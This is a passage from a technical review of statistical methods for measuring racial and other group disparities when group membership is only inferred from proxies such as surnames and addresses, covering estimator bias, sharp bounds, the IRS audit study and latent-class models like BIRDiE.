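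Dividing by 0.73, as if the labelling errors were random, would make the estimate worse by raising it to 15.5. If the two groups had the same average pay, but pay within each group still differed as much between rich and poor areas, the auditor would find a gap of 4 that does not exist.

Farahat gives an exact formula for such cases, which adds two terms to the attenuated gap, one for missed members and one for non-members wrongly labelled as members. Each term depends on how far the mislabelled people's outcomes differ from those of correctly labelled people in the same true group. The extra terms can also shrink the gap further. In one test, Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not and estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. The estimated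 pay difference was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction.

Most of that error came from which jobs the model missed. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two-thirds of the bias disappeared. Farahat also drew 200 new samples of the same size from the postings, and none of the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer.

In the insurance study, Xin and colleagues found that the labels exaggerated differences between ZIP codes. The method's net overcount of Black voters rose by about 22 for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the statewide share. Voters in heavily Black ZIP codes were therefore overrepresented among the people labelled Black. Premiums also tended to be higher in those ZIP codes, which raised the average premium for people labelled Black.

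The way Xin and colleagues assigned premiums probably made this effect unusually strong. Lacking the voters' own premiums, they gave each voter the average quote for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code, with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. After accounting for age and sex, premiums could therefore differ only by ZIP code, which the race-guessing method also used. Real premiums would also vary with driving record and credit, so the overstatement might be smaller in an insurer's own file. Because of this design, the reported-race gap of 2.655 reflects where voters live, their age and their sex, and cannot show whether insurers treat Black and White drivers in the same ZIP code differently.

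Adding controls did not remove the overstatement. With age and sex in the regression, the Black–White gap was 2.550 with reported race and 3.263 with proxy labels. Adding each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these gaps to 1.736 and 2.272. For Asian and Hispanic voters, however, reported race and proxy labels gave gaps within about 5% of each other once the regression included controls. The method had found a smaller share of the Asian voters than of the Black voters, so its accuracy for a group was a poor guide to whether the labels would distort that group's gap.

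### Using labels or probabilities

An auditor can also use group probabilities without turning them into labels. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compare two ways of estimating the difference in loan approval rates between an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one:

- The threshold estimator assigns an applicant to a group if the probability exceeds a cutoff, such as 80%, and drops applicants who reach it for neither group. It then compares the approval rates of the labelled groups.
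- The weighted estimator counts every applicant in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to the advantaged group counts as 0.7 of a person there and 0.3 of a person in the other group.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) study a third method, regressing the outcome on the group probabilities, in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. If approval depends only on group, an area's approval rate rises in a straight line with its share of the advantaged group. The regression fits this line and extends it to hypothetical areas made up entirely of one group or the other.

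A small example shows how much the choice matters. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The auditor knows only these shares and each neighbourhood's approval rate. The table compares the three estimates, in percentage points, under different lending rules. The first two rules are from Chen and colleagues.

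| Lending rule | True gap | Threshold of 50% | Weighted | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Rich area: approve 70% of the advantaged and 80% of the disadvantaged. Poor area: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | 115 |
| In both areas, approve 70% of the advantaged and 50% of the disadvantaged | 20 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

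When approval depends only on the neighbourhood, the weighted estimator is exactly right, the threshold estimator is far too high, and the regression gives an impossible answer. When approval depends only on group, the regression is right and the other two estimates are too low. Under the second rule, all three estimates are too high.

Chen and colleagues prove a simple formula for the error of the weighted estimator. Let u be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let y be the outcome and let v stand for the proxies. If the probabilities are correct, then in a large file the estimate of the group's average outcome is off by

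−E[Cov(u, y | v)] / Pr(u = 1)

The covariance measures whether members do better or worse than non-members with the same proxies, and E averages it over everyone in the file. With two groups, the errors in the two group averages have opposite signs. If u marks the advantaged group, the error in the gap is therefore −E[Cov(u, y | v)] divided by Pr(u = 1)·Pr(u = 0). Under the last rule in the table, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.042. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.168, so the estimated gap is 16.8 points too low, at 3.2 instead of 20.

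Calibrated probabilities give good group counts, but weighting outcomes by them counts some of each group's outcomes toward the other group's average. The weighted estimator therefore understates the gap if the advantaged group does better than its neighbours from the other group, and overstates it if the advantaged group does worse. It is correct if neighbours from the two groups do equally well on average. This limits its value for finding unequal treatment of similar people, because such treatment is one cause of differences between neighbours' outcomes.

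The threshold estimator includes people from the wrong group and leaves out members of the right group who live in mixed areas or in areas where the other group predominates. Leaving people out usually exaggerates the gap, because the people still labelled as members of the disadvantaged group live in the most segregated and often the poorest places. A higher cutoff reduces the number of wrong labels but leaves out more people, so it can make the estimate worse.

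The auditor often cannot tell from the file which estimator to trust. Under the last rule in the table, the bank approves 64% of applicants in the rich area and 56% in the poor one. A bank that approved applicants at those rates regardless of group would produce the same figures, but the true gap would be 3.2 points instead of 20. An auditor who gives a single number has to assume something about how neighbourhoods affect approval. The auditor can instead report a range, which the next section covers.

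### Why the lending studies disagree

Mortgage files usually record race, so researchers can use them to test these methods, but the results seem to conflict. Xin and colleagues cite two studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps in mortgage data: Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang's *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018). They also cite Voicu (2018), where some ways of using proxies understated the gaps. Poor prediction alone does not explain the overstatement, because Zhang found that BISG predicted reported race better than the other proxies tested.

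Chen and colleagues got both results from one file of about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data lack surnames, so the researchers used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the group probabilities. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them.

Both errors have the expected causes. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those elsewhere, which made the threshold estimate too high. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which made the weighted estimate too low. Much of the disagreement in the literature may therefore come from how the studies used the proxies, although the other studies also differed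 in their data and controls.

Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement larger. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cutoff is safer, because the two sources of error happened to offset each other more at 50% and might not do so in another dataset. For Asian applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, the threshold estimator could overstate or understate the gap depending on the cutoff, while the weighted estimator understated it only slightly.

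Labelling errors can understate a gap, as in small-business lending. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) examines about 12,000 applicants to an online loan marketplace between 2017 and 2019. It estimates applicants' race from LinkedIn photographs, partly because a lender who discriminates acts on the race it perceives. By this measure, lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often than others. With BISG, the estimated gap was 1.3 points.

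Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may be responding to regulators' use of BISG. A lender can reduce the measured gap by approving more people whom BISG is likely to label Black, whether or not they are Black. Their finding fits this theory, but ordinary attenuation could also explain it. In a second file, of pandemic relief loans, the correlation between self-reported Black identity and BISG's Black label was 0.52. If BISG labels about the right number of people Black, P + Q − 1 equals that correlation. A gap of 2.3 points would then shrink to about 1.2 even if lenders ignored BISG. The comparison is rough because it combines two different groups of borrowers.

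Other researchers have tried to reduce the error by changing the estimator or the proxies. The regression on probabilities needs calibrated probabilities and proxies that are unrelated to the outcome within each group. Fisher and colleagues describe a simulation by Pace that shows why the second condition matters. The regression worked when a lender charged a fee based directly on race, but it was clearly biased when the fee depended on the income of the borrower's neighbourhood.

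Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the address and calculating the probabilities from surnames alone. This makes the estimates less precise but removes the assumption that differences between neighbourhoods are unrelated to approval. The method still assumes that surnames are unrelated to approval, which may not hold for names linked to income, such as Gupta among Asian Americans. A later section covers BIRDiE, McCartan and colleagues' method, which also relies on surnames.

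In a test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, Fisher and colleagues estimated the Black approval rate as a percentage of the White one. Their approach had a typical error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the weighted estimator. They also adjusted the racial shares for applicants' income, so the improvement does not come from the estimator alone. Public mortgage records omit surnames and the data were partly synthetic, so the test provides little evidence on whether real surnames are unrelated to approval within a race. All three authors are affiliated with Stratyfy, which sells fair-lending software.

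Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) changed the proxies instead. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, they found that BISG gave especially poor estimates of mortgage approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants, while models that also used information about the setting were much more accurate. The covariance formula suggests why this can work. If the probabilities correctly account for the outcome as well as the name and address, no covariance remains and the weighted estimator is unbiased. But learning such probabilities requires records from a similar setting that include both race and the outcome, which an auditor may not have.

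### Advertising audits that miss real skew

Social-media platforms use algorithms to decide which users see an ad, and these algorithms may show a job ad to relatively few Black users even if the employer wanted to reach everyone. To test for this, auditors run two ads for the same audience, one that they expect the algorithm to skew and one that should be neutral, and compare the share of Black users among the people who saw each ad. Running the ads at the same time rules out other explanations, such as who was online.

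The platform reports only totals, so the auditor must choose an audience whose race is known beforehand. Only a few states' voter files record race. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann study audits that use BISG labels instead. They prove that, in their model, labelling errors always make a real skew look smaller and cannot create one where none exists.

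Suppose an algorithm delivers a job ad to Black users at 80% of the normal rate and to everyone else at 120%. If the audience is half Black and half White, 40% of the ad's viewers are Black, compared with 50% for a neutral ad, so the skew is 10 percentage points. In Imana and colleagues' sample of North Carolina voters, about half the people whom BISG labelled Black at a 50% cutoff were not Black, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. With these error rates, the measured skew would be only 3.3 points. If about 650 people saw each ad, the true skew would be 3.6 standard errors from zero and easy to detect, while the measured skew would be 1.2 standard errors from zero and not statistically significant.

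In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed skews when the ad reached Black users at 74% to 92% of the normal rate. Larger audiences and higher BISG cutoffs both narrowed this range, but a higher cutoff excludes people whose race is hard to infer from their names, which makes it harder to assemble a large enough audience.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the platform's totals and the error rates of the labels:

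1. Estimate from a voter file how many people labelled Black are not Black, and how many labelled White are Black.
2. Write two equations for the numbers of people labelled Black and labelled White who should see the ad, given these error rates. The only unknowns are the normal delivery rate and the skew.
3. Put in the totals from the platform and solve for both unknowns.
4. Use the solution to estimate how many Black and White people saw each ad, and repeat the significance test with these numbers.

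The corrected test detected the skews that the ordinary test had missed. However, Imana and colleagues used expected error rates in the simulations and left random variation in the errors for later work. The correction enlarges chance differences as well as hidden skews, and the significance test does not allow for this. The corrected test may therefore raise false alarms more often than its stated 5% rate, and the simulations do not show how much more often.

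The proof also assumes that the algorithm responds to users' true race. As Imana and colleagues acknowledge, a real platform is more likely to have learned proxies for race from its user data. If it favours certain neighbourhoods, for example, a Black user in a mostly White area may receive the same ads as the neighbours, and BISG may also label that user White. The labelling errors are then related to who sees the ad, and the measured skew could exceed the true skew.

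## Bounding the gap when proxies cannot determine it

An auditor can report the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data instead of relying on any one of the estimators in the previous section. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to calculate these bounds with the files that auditors usually have.

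### Two files that cannot be joined

The lender's file records each applicant's proxies, such as surname and ZIP code, and whether the lender approved the loan. A second file, such as the census tables, gives each group's share among people with the same proxies. Neither file records both the loan decision and the group, and the auditor cannot match the two files person by person.

Sort the applicants into cells, each containing everyone with the same proxies. For one cell, the auditor knows only the totals in this table:

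| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 60% |
| Denied | ? | ? | 40% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The lender's file supplies the totals on the right, and the second file supplies those at the bottom. Any one of the four missing entries would determine the other three, but neither file contains any of them. Kallus and colleagues prove that the overall gap is not identified if even a small part of the population is in cells like this one, where both groups are present and the lender approved some applicants and denied others.

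### The range within one cell

The lender may have approved no members in this cell, because there are enough non-members to account for all the approvals. It may also have approved every member, because members make up 30% of the cell and the lender approved 60% of it. The members' approval rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

Now suppose 95% of the cell are members and the lender again approved 60%. Non-members can account for at most 5 of those 60 percentage points, so approved members make up at least 55% of the cell. The members' approval rate is therefore at least 55/95, or 57.9%. It reaches its maximum of 60/95, or 63.2%, if all the approvals went to members.

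In general, let m be the members' share of the cell and a the share approved. The share of the cell who are both members and approved lies between

max(0, m + a − 1) and min(m, a)

Dividing both limits by m gives the range for the members' approval rate. Before this division, the limits differ by the smallest of m, 1 − m, a and 1 − a. A cell is therefore informative if nearly everyone in it belongs to one group or nearly everyone gets the same decision. It provides no information about a group's approval rate if the group's share of the cell is smaller than both the cell's overall approval rate and its denial rate, as is common for small minorities.

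The same reasoning works for salaries. At one extreme the members are the best-paid 30% of the cell, and at the other they are the worst-paid 30%.

### From cells to the overall gap

To find the largest possible gap, the auditor assigns members as many approvals as possible in every cell, then adds up the results and calculates each group's approval rate. Assigning members as few approvals as possible gives the smallest gap. Because neither file links the split of approvals in one cell to the split in another, the range between these two gaps is sharp, meaning that it contains every gap that fits both files and no others.

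The lender from the previous section approves 70% of advantaged applicants and 50% of disadvantaged ones in both a rich and a poor area, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. Each area has 100 applicants. The table shows the range of possible gaps for different degrees of segregation.

| Advantaged share in the rich and poor areas | Approval rates in the two areas | Possible gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
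| 70% and 30% | 64% and 56% | −52 to 68 |
| 90% and 10% | 68% and 52% | −4 to 36 |
| 95% and 5% | 69% and 51% | 8 to 28 |

In the first row, all 64 approvals in the rich area could have gone to advantaged applicants, along with 30 of the 56 in the poor area. The lender would then have approved 94 of the 100 advantaged applicants and 26 of the 100 disadvantaged ones, a gap of 68 points. With this lending rule, each area must be about 92% one group before the auditor can tell which group the lender favours.

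Kallus and colleagues also allow for random error in the two files. They use one part of the data to fit the models that predict group and outcome, then apply those models to the rest. Correction terms keep modest errors in the models from shifting the ends of the range much. They then add a margin at each end. If zero still lies outside the range, the auditor has established the direction of the gap without assuming anything about how neighbourhoods or surnames affect approval.

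The calculation assumes that the second file gives the right group shares for the people in the first. If a ZIP code's borrowers differ in group makeup from its residents, the range can miss the true gap. This requirement is harder to meet when the auditor wants to compare people who are alike in the allowed factors, because each combination of factors needs its own range. The auditor then needs to know, for example, what share of people with a given surname, ZIP code and credit score are Black, which census tables do not report.

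With three or more groups, the gaps constrain one another, since an approval that goes to a Black applicant cannot also go to an Asian one. The possible combinations of gaps form a region instead of a single range. Kallus and colleagues trace the region's outline by choosing many directions, such as "both gaps as large as possible", and finding the farthest point the data allow in each. Each search is a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear formulas, which computers solve routinely.

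### Assumptions that narrow the range

If group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxies, the range shrinks to the single value that the weighted estimator gives. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for most audits, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture every link between race and approval.

A milder assumption is that the share of approved applicants who are Black changes smoothly with income. If applicants earning $50,000 and $51,000 are alike in most ways, this share should be nearly the same at both incomes. The auditor sets a limit on how quickly the share can change with income and discards every split of the approvals that breaks it. If no split satisfies the limit, the auditor knows it is too strict, but the files cannot confirm that a looser limit is correct. McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surnames are unrelated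 to the outcome among people of the same race and place, which yields a single estimate. The next section explains their method.

### Measures that depend on true outcomes

Comparing approval rates ignores whether applicants would have repaid. An auditor may prefer the true positive rate, which is the approval rate among applicants who would repay. Both the numerator and denominator of a group's true positive rate are unknown, because the auditor does not know how many of the group's members would repay or how many of those the lender approved.

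Suppose 90% of a cell are members and 10% are non-members. Of the whole cell, 40% are approved applicants who would repay, 20% are denied applicants who would repay, and the remaining 40% would default. If all the non-members are denied applicants who would repay, the members' true positive rate is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If all the non-members are approved applicants who would repay, the rate is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%.

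With two groups and no extra assumptions, the auditor can apply such limits in every cell at once and calculate the sharp range from a formula. With more groups or a smoothness limit, the fraction makes the optimisation harder. Kallus and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program by fixing the denominator of each group's fraction, the share of all applicants who belong to that group and would repay. They solve the program for a grid of possible denominators and keep the most extreme answer.

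The method requires the true outcome for everyone. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so this measure suits settings where the right decision becomes known regardless of what the algorithm recommended.

### Mortgages and blood thinners

Kallus and colleagues tested the ranges on mortgage records from 2011 and 2012 that include applicants' self-reported race. They hid race in a random sample of 14,903 applications from White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000, and used the full set of such records as the second file. The proxies were county, income, or both.

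Every range contained the true gap, but all were "fairly wide", and none ruled out a gap of zero. The paper plots the widths but doesn't give figures for them. Random error was small, so a larger sample would not have narrowed the ranges much. Income alone gave the widest ranges, and adding income to county hardly narrowed the county ranges. The cell formula shows why counties work poorly. If 10% of a county's applicants are Black and lenders deny 20% of the county's applications, the denials could include every Black applicant or none.

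Assuming smoothness helped a little. With income as the proxy and the strictest smoothness limit that the data allowed, the range showed that lenders approved White applicants either more often than Black applicants or about equally often. The size of any gap remained unclear, as did the direction of the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. The test used no surnames, so it does not show how narrow the ranges would be with BISG.

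The second application had much better proxies. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. The data covered 4,891 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues fitted a regression that recommends a high or low dose, and asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Their proxies for race were variants of two genes, the patient's other medications, or both.

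With the genetic proxies, the range showed that the regression was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who did. For Black patients compared with everyone else, the range showed a gap in their favour, but only when genes and medications were combined. Even then, it did not show the direction of the gap between Black and White patients. The direction was probably easier to determine in the comparison with everyone else because that group included the Asian patients, for whom the regression did worse.

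These proxies were informative because the genes help predict both a patient's race and the right dose of warfarin. A loan auditor rarely has anything comparable.

### Using two biased estimates as bounds

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether it nevertheless audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They used about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000 (0.53%). They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood (an area of 600 to 3,000 people). These probabilities averaged 12.2%.

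Kallus and colleagues' ranges could not show which group was audited more. If every audited taxpayer had been Black, the audit rate would have been about 4.3% for Black taxpayers and zero for everyone else. If none had been Black, everyone else's rate would have been 0.6%. Without proxies, the gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.6 to 4.3 percentage points. Because audits are so rare, the make-up of a cell with an average audit rate narrows this range only if at least about 99.5% of the cell belongs to one group.

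Elzayn and colleagues turned instead to two estimators from the previous section, the weighted estimator and the regression on probabilities. Let y be 1 for an audited taxpayer, u be 1 for a Black taxpayer, b be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black, and D be the true gap. If the probabilities are calibrated, then in a large file

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(y, u | b)] / Var(u)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(y, b | u)] / Var(b)

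The first formula is a version of Chen and colleagues' bias formula. The second follows from the definition of a regression slope, Cov(y, b)/Var(b). Part of that covariance arises because Black taxpayers have both a different audit rate and higher estimated probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, this part equals D·Var(b), and dividing it by Var(b) gives the D in the formula. The rest is the covariance among people of the same race.

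The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate is too low, so the true gap still lies between them. When the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction, and the true gap lies outside the range between them. Under the second lending rule in the previous section, for example, both estimates were too high.

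There were reasons to expect two positive signs. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim tax credits for children may be more likely to be audited. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher at some lower income levels.

To check the signs of the two covariances, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive and statistically significant, and matches in six other states gave similar results. The audit gap among registered voters in one state may differ from the national gap, but the method requires only that the signs be the same.

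| Taxpayers | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
| Did not claim it | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

For all taxpayers, the estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4. For people who did not claim it, the 0.18 in the last row is not a reliable upper limit, because the sign of the second covariance was uncertain and the true gap in the North Carolina records was slightly above the regression estimate.

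The formulas also require calibrated probabilities. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) linked tax data to recorded race and found that the name-and-address method overstates the chance that non-White people are White, which led it to understate differences in the Earned Income Tax Credit between White and non-White taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues obtained similar audit gaps after recalibrating their probabilities with the North Carolina records, so miscalibration is unlikely to explain their finding.

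These gaps are not adjusted for differences between taxpayers' returns. But Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to estimate how much tax people really owed, and found that the IRS audited Black claimants of the credit more often than others who had underreported by similar amounts. They attribute much of the gap to the IRS's choice to look for wrongly claimed credits. They also simulated selecting the claimants who had underreported the most tax from any source. The audit rate in that simulation was 0.74% for Black claimants and 1.63% for others, compared with actual rates of about 3.0% and 1.0%.

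### What followed at the tax agency

The study first appeared in January 2023. In May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the study, but warned of "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) reported that internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits in fiscal year 2024. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of choosing whom to audit.

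The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reviewed these efforts in May 2025. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirms the cut in audits but concludes that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year but, according to TIGTA, did not yet have results from its changes.

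Moving audits towards unreported business income, as the simulation suggests, would take more staff time. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants, although they expect the extra tax found to exceed the extra cost. The IRS has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In September 2026, Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on those two groups.

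### Whether the ranges are too wide to act on

When the auditor has only names and addresses and makes no further assumptions, the bounds are usually too wide to be useful, especially for small groups and rare outcomes. A regulator can do little with a range from −52 to 68 points, and a lender could cite it to dismiss any complaint.

Replacing the range with a single number from the same files adds no information and hides the assumption behind that number, which the range makes visible. The ranges also show which data are worth collecting. In the warfarin study, adding medications to genes made it possible to settle a question that could not be settled with either alone, while in the mortgage study adding income to county was almost useless.

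How narrow a range must be depends on the decision. The upper estimate of the tax-audit gap is about two-thirds larger than the lower one. That difference would matter a great deal to a court calculating compensation, but it mattered much less to the IRS, because either estimate was reason to review how it selected returns.

The lower limit of the narrower range requires that the IRS audit Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Elzayn and colleagues could test this because they had self-reported race for some taxpayers. An auditor without such a sample would have to argue for the assumptions behind both limits. If only the assumption behind the lower limit is defensible, the weighted estimate still gives a minimum for the gap, which may be enough to justify collecting real labels.

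## Latent-class models that combine proxies with outcomes

An auditor who wants a single number instead of a range can assume that group membership explains why certain recorded facts tend to occur together. Statisticians call this a latent-class model. Suppose applicants with certain surnames also tend to live in a certain district, and the lender turns down both kinds of applicants unusually often. If group membership is the only reason these three facts are linked, the auditor can use the strength of the links to calculate how large the group is and how often the lender denies its members.

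### Three facts about each applicant

The model assumes that the facts are independent within each group. Among members, for example, people with a listed surname are no more likely than others to live in the district or to be denied by the lender.

Surname and district alone give the auditor too little information. They form four possible combinations whose shares add up to 100%, so the file supplies only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the members' share of all applicants and, for each of the two groups, the share with a listed surname and the share living in the district. Adding denials gives eight combinations, and so seven independent numbers. It also adds two unknowns, the denial rate in each group, so there are now as many numbers as unknowns.

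The seven equations have a neat solution. Let p be the members' share of applicants, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between members and non-members in the rates of listed surnames, living in the district and denial. The auditor wants d₃. Independence within groups implies that

Cov(surname, district) = p(1 − p)·d₁d₂

and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. Multiplying the two covariances that involve denial and dividing by the third therefore leaves p(1 − p)·d₃². To find p, the auditor subtracts the average from each of the three variables, multiplies the results for each applicant and averages the products over the file. This average, T, equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)·d₁d₂d₃. Its square divided by the product of the three covariances is (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)), which depends only on p.

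In a made-up file, 20% of applicants are members. Of the members, 80% have a listed surname, 70% live in the district and 50% are denied. The rates for non-members are 10%, 20% and 20%. The auditor doesn't see these rates, but does see that the covariance is 0.056 for surname and district, 0.0336 for surname and denial, and 0.024 for district and denial, and that T is 0.01008. The last formula gives 2.25, so p(1 − p) is 0.16 and p is either 20% or 80%. Then d₃² = 0.0336 × 0.024/(0.056 × 0.16) = 0.09, so the gap in denial rates is 30 percentage points.

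The two values of p describe the same solution with the names of the groups swapped. Either the lender denies a group making up 20% of applicants more often, or it denies a group making up 80% of applicants less often. The file doesn't show which group is which, so the auditor has to know from elsewhere that the listed surnames are common among, say, Hispanic people.

### When the solution is unique

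Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, derive general conditions from a theorem by J. Kruskal. For each of three variables, write a table with one row per group that lists the probability of each value. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I for which every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r groups, the solution is unique up to swapping names if

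I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For two groups the sum must reach 6. Each table has two rows and can contribute at most 2, so all three variables must be distributed differently in the two groups. This is a problem for an audit because the condition fails if the lender treats the groups alike. The auditor can still tell that the gap is zero, since denial is then uncorrelated with surname and district while those two remain correlated with each other. But the file no longer determines the size of the group. If the gap is small but not zero, the estimate of p depends on ratios of tiny numbers and requires a very large file.

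Such exceptions have probability zero if the true rates are drawn at random. Allman and colleagues call a model generically identifiable if it is identified apart from these exceptions. Three yes-or-no variables are enough for generic identifiability with two groups, and five are enough with three or four groups. An auditor with more than three variables can combine them into three composite ones. The result also extends to continuous outcomes such as salaries, by dividing them into bands, and does not require the noise to follow a bell curve.

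Comparing the number of independent proportions in the data with the number of unknowns can rule a model out, but it cannot show that the model has a unique solution. With four yes-or-no variables and three groups, there are 15 proportions for 14 unknowns, yet Allman and colleagues cite a proof that infinitely many solutions fit. Two variables are never enough, however many values each can take. With four values each and two groups, they supply 15 proportions for 13 unknowns, but Kruskal showed that the solution is not unique. All these results assume that the number of groups is known. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) gives conditions of the same kind for models with covariates, and a regression audit's allowed factors would enter as those covariates.

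### When something else links the facts

The estimates depend mainly on the assumption that the variables are independent within each group, which the auditor cannot test with only three yes-or-no variables. The model has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven numbers to estimate them, so the model can fit perfectly even when the assumption is false.

Suppose the surnames and addresses are as before, but the lender looks only at addresses, denying 50% of applicants in the district and 20% elsewhere. It then denies 41% of members and 26% of non-members, a gap of 15 points that disappears between applicants from the same area. The formulas give a gap of 30 points and a group that makes up 30% of applicants. This group is exactly the district's residents, whom the auditor might mistakenly report as an ethnic group.

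A fourth yes-or-no variable would supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six spare numbers could reveal some failures of this kind. A method described below uses another remedy, which is to compare only people who live in the same district.

### Regressions with a mislabelled group

Econometricians study a closely related problem, in which a yes-or-no variable in a regression, such as whether a worker has a degree, is recorded wrongly for some people. They want to estimate the difference in average outcomes between the true groups. According to *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018), Mahajan (2006) and Lewbel (2007) recovered this difference using the error-prone label and one extra variable. The label, the extra variable and the outcome resemble the three facts in the loan example. The extra variable must be related to the true group but,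 among people in the same true group, unrelated to both the labelling mistakes and the outcome. If members are also more likely than non-members to get the label, the auditor can tell which group is which.

The extra variable can be a second error-prone measurement of the same attribute, an approach that dates from at least 1999, according to *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019). An auditor might pair a guess from surnames with a guess from photographs, provided the errors in the two have unrelated causes. People of mixed race could violate that condition, because both methods could easily misclassify them. The same paper notes that Hu (2008) extended the results to more than two groups. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) lists work by Chen, Hu and Lewbel (2008) that replaces the extra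 variable with an assumption about the shape of the noise.

Most of these results require the true group to be unrelated to the noise. This requirement fails if the auditor has left out a legitimate factor that differs between groups, such as experience. Mahajan proposed an extension for such cases, but DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno (2017) pointed out that it does not hold.

### BIRDiE: surnames as the extra variable

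McCartan and colleagues use surnames as the extra variable in a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It starts from BISG's group probabilities, which estimate what share of the people with each surname in each place belong to each race. These estimates remove most of the unknowns and identify which race each latent class represents, so the auditor only has to estimate each race's average outcome in each place.

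BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded traits. For party registration, this means that White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats. The weighted estimator instead assumes that White and Black voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to register as Democrats, which is much harder to believe.

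Suppose two surnames, Ames and Bell, are equally common in one town. Members make up 90% of people named Ames and 10% of people named Bell. The average outcome, such as the share of loan applications approved, is 0.58 for Ames and 0.42 for Bell. If members average M and non-members average N whatever their surname, then

0.9M + 0.1N = 0.58

0.1M + 0.9N = 0.42

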